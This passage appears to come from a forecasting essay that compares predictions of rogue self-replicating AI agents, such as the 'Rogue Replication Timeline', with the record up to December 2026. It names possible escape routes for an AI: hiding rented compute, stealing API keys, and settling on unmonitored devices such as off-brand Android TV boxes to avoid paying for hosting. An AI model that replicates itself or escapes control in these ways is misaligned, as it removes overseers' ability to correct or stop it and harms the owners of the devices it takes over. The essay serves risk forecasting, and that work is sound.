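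According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a November 2024 analysis, METR thought it would be difficult to locate the hidden computing power of rogue agents. METR's staff disagreed about whether such agents would reach a large scale.

The lack of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against a large wave than against a single quiet system. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a single quiet system exists, and a 30% chance that the public would have learned of it by now if it did. Hearing nothing lowers the chance that it exists only to 23%. If a wave of 100,000 copies were also 30% likely, but the public had a 95% chance of noticing it, hearing nothing would lower the chance of the wave to 2%. These probabilities are invented, but most reasonable alternatives would also give a much larger drop for the wave.

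It is hard to see how 100,000 copies could have stayed hidden. To rent one A100 each at May 2026 prices, they would have to raise $73 million to $146 million every month, and some of their customers, victims or cloud suppliers would surely complain.

### Which steps came true

| Step | Rogue Replication Timeline | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capable closed model | Early 2026 | Probably right for simplified tests; not shown for months of self-support |
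| Comparable open-weight model | About six months later, in mid-2026 | Right for simplified tests: GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| First uncontrolled systems | Almost immediately after release | None confirmed after more than five months |
| Growth | About 100,000 copies by November 2026 | No confirmed copies |

The best evidence on the first two steps comes from Anthropic. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that the simplification matters because the researchers had removed some security steps.

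CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in cyber skills and one from December 2025 overall. Closed models that could pass the same simplified tests were therefore probably available by February, which fits Ånestrand's forecast of "early 2026". GLM-5.2 came out in June, which fits the forecast of mid-2026.

This is a good result for a forecast made a year ahead, but it does not confirm a lag of exactly six months. Ånestrand counts from the day a developer builds the closed model, while CAISI's estimate of four to six months counts from public release. If a company had a capable model in-house in late 2025, the first step came a little earlier, and the lag was a little longer, than the scenario assumed. The two errors would cancel out, and the open-weight date would still be right.

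Nobody can judge the growth estimate separately until a first system starts replicating. Zhou and Freeman think a replicator spreading through cheap household devices might double within days. If it doubled every three days and never ran out of targets, it would grow from one copy to 100,000 in about 50 days. The scenario's growth rate may still prove reasonable, even though its total for November was wrong.

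### Why no wave followed

The lag did not cause the miss, because GLM-5.2 arrived on time and a longer lag would have delayed it. Two main explanations remain, apart from the possibility that a small system exists unnoticed.

One possibility is that the scenario set the threshold too low. A model that can copy itself between test machines may still be unable to find suitable targets, get past real defences or pay its bills. In that case, no model has yet been shown to be capable of full autonomous replication, and GLM-5.2's release should not have been expected to start the wave. The other possibility is that GLM-5.2 was capable enough, but the delay between release and event is longer than Ånestrand assumed. People who would launch such an agent may lack the skill, or the money to host a large model.

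The low threshold seems the more likely explanation. Since the summer, anyone with an account has been able to rent closed models stronger than GLM-5.2 without paying for a multi-GPU server. If hosting costs were the only obstacle, some agent on a rented model should have become self-supporting by now, but the public record contains only small efforts such as the book sale in *OpenLife*. This argument is not conclusive, because providers of closed models may have blocked promising attempts and a successful agent would have good reason to stay hidden.

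Hosting costs are nonetheless central to the dispute about how soon a system could appear. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, considers runaway replication completely unrealistic for now, because the smartest current models need massive data centres and few places could host them. This objection is strong for copies of frontier models but much weaker for small models such as Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one GPU and has copied itself, though only onto easy targets.

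Ånestrand did consider model size, but mainly as a limit on how large a wave could grow. In reply to a comment on the Rogue Replication Timeline, Ånestrand estimated that Agent-2 was so large that no more than a few million uncontrolled copies could run. Size may matter much earlier, by preventing the first copy from earning enough to cover its running costs.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the threshold was too low, the lag has not started yet. If a closed model reached the real threshold in December 2026, a six-month lag would put an equally capable open-weight model in June 2027. If the delay was too short, a capable enough open-weight model is already out and the lag no longer matters. A replicating system could then appear whenever hosting becomes cheap enough or a skilled person decides to try.

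### The objection to *AI 2027*

The original *AI 2027* says almost nothing about open-weight models, and a reader asked its authors why. In their story, developers in 2027 are seriously worried about losing control of their own models. If open-weight models trail by about a year, anyone could download a model with the same abilities in 2028 and run it with few or no safeguards. The reader could not see how a model could be terrifying one year and not worth mentioning the next. The same question applied to biology, since a closed model in the story can design a catastrophic organism by February 2028, so an open-weight one should be able to by February 2029.

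One author replied, stressing that the team had thought about this only a little and was not confident in the answer. In the author's view, a minor developer might release an equivalent of the February 2027 model some time in 2028, though the obvious risks could prevent it. By then, many superintelligent systems would be working for governments and companies. They would probably find a terrorist group that used the open-weight model, and if they failed, they would know how to limit the damage. The author encouraged the reader to write a scenario that took the other view.

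The reply depends on how much AI improves during the lag. In *AI 2027*, models go from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them within a year, so a year-old model faces overwhelming opposition. If progress were slower, or the lag were six months instead of twelve, the defenders' advantage would be smaller. Defenders would also have to use that advantage on the neglected computers where an agent is most likely to settle.

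Even if the reply is right about how much harm an open-weight agent could do, it gives little reason to think that no such agent would exist, since even powerful defenders may not bother to remove one that does little damage. The author also argued that few groups want to build a supervirus, and would have been more worried by evidence of, for example, ten groups that lacked only the knowledge. More people might launch a replicating agent. The reader's objection therefore still applies to forecasts of the first uncontrolled system, and Ånestrand's timeline is one attempt to account for it.

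### Other dated forecasts

Few other public forecasts separate closed models from open-weight ones, and several are based on very little. The Metaculus question *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had a median date of November 5, 2026, with a 50% range from December 2025 to October 2027. Only two people had contributed, so the forecast deserves almost no weight. Its accuracy depends on whether self-replication means passing a simplified test or surviving outside one, the same distinction that applies to Ånestrand's first step.

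Forecasters underestimated how soon an AI would gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment. The 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) gave a median date of July 2028 and a 25% chance that it would happen before January 30, 2027. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 appears to fit the question, two years before the median. The self-supporting agents in Ånestrand's timeline, by contrast, are late. This is some evidence that earning money and staying in operation are harder for agents than hacking, as their weak results on ordinary paid work also suggest.

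In early 2025, traders on Manifold gave an 82% chance that an AI system would spread to at least 50 devices before 2030. The absence of such a case by December 2026 is only weak evidence against their forecast. If the chance were the same every month, the forecast would imply about a 54% probability of no such case by now, and a higher probability if the traders expected the risk to rise as models improved. The same constant chance would imply about a 66% probability of a case in the remaining three years.

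Most of the more recent predictions are for 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet could be six to twelve months away, or between March and September 2027. He was describing a possibility, in an essay that called on the industry to slow down, and taking over the internet would require far more than one self-supporting agent. The essayist who singled out Kimi K3 as possibly capable enough expects self-replicating weights by the end of 2027. That forecast is based mainly on falling costs and partly on an automated forecasting service's answer, so it adds little independent evidence.

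Participants in an online discussion in the second half of 2026 expected something smaller and sooner. One predicted that by the end of the year there would be a self-replicating agent that people could not eradicate, and that it would make almost no difference to daily life. Another thought July 2027 was more likely and expected a worm that steals idle GPUs, such as poorly secured ones at universities. A third gave a 30% chance that such an agent already existed. They also disagreed about how replication would first happen. The first participant thought the earliest replicator would steal the access keys that let software use hosted models, and that agents carrying their own weights would come later. If so, the earliest event might still involve an open-weight model running on a company's servers.

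The next forecast that can be checked concerns the second lag, the wait for a capable model that is cheap to host. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they should match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026, and small replicators might be possible soon afterwards.

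That would make the second lag about six months for this skill, shorter than the nine months estimated from general test scores for a model on one data-centre GPU. Such a replicator could run on devices like off-brand Android TV boxes, which can't be shut down centrally and which their owners rarely check. It wouldn't have to pay rent, so it could avoid the problem of earning money, which has probably held back larger agents. But it would still have to break into real devices, and the tests left out some of the security it would face on them.
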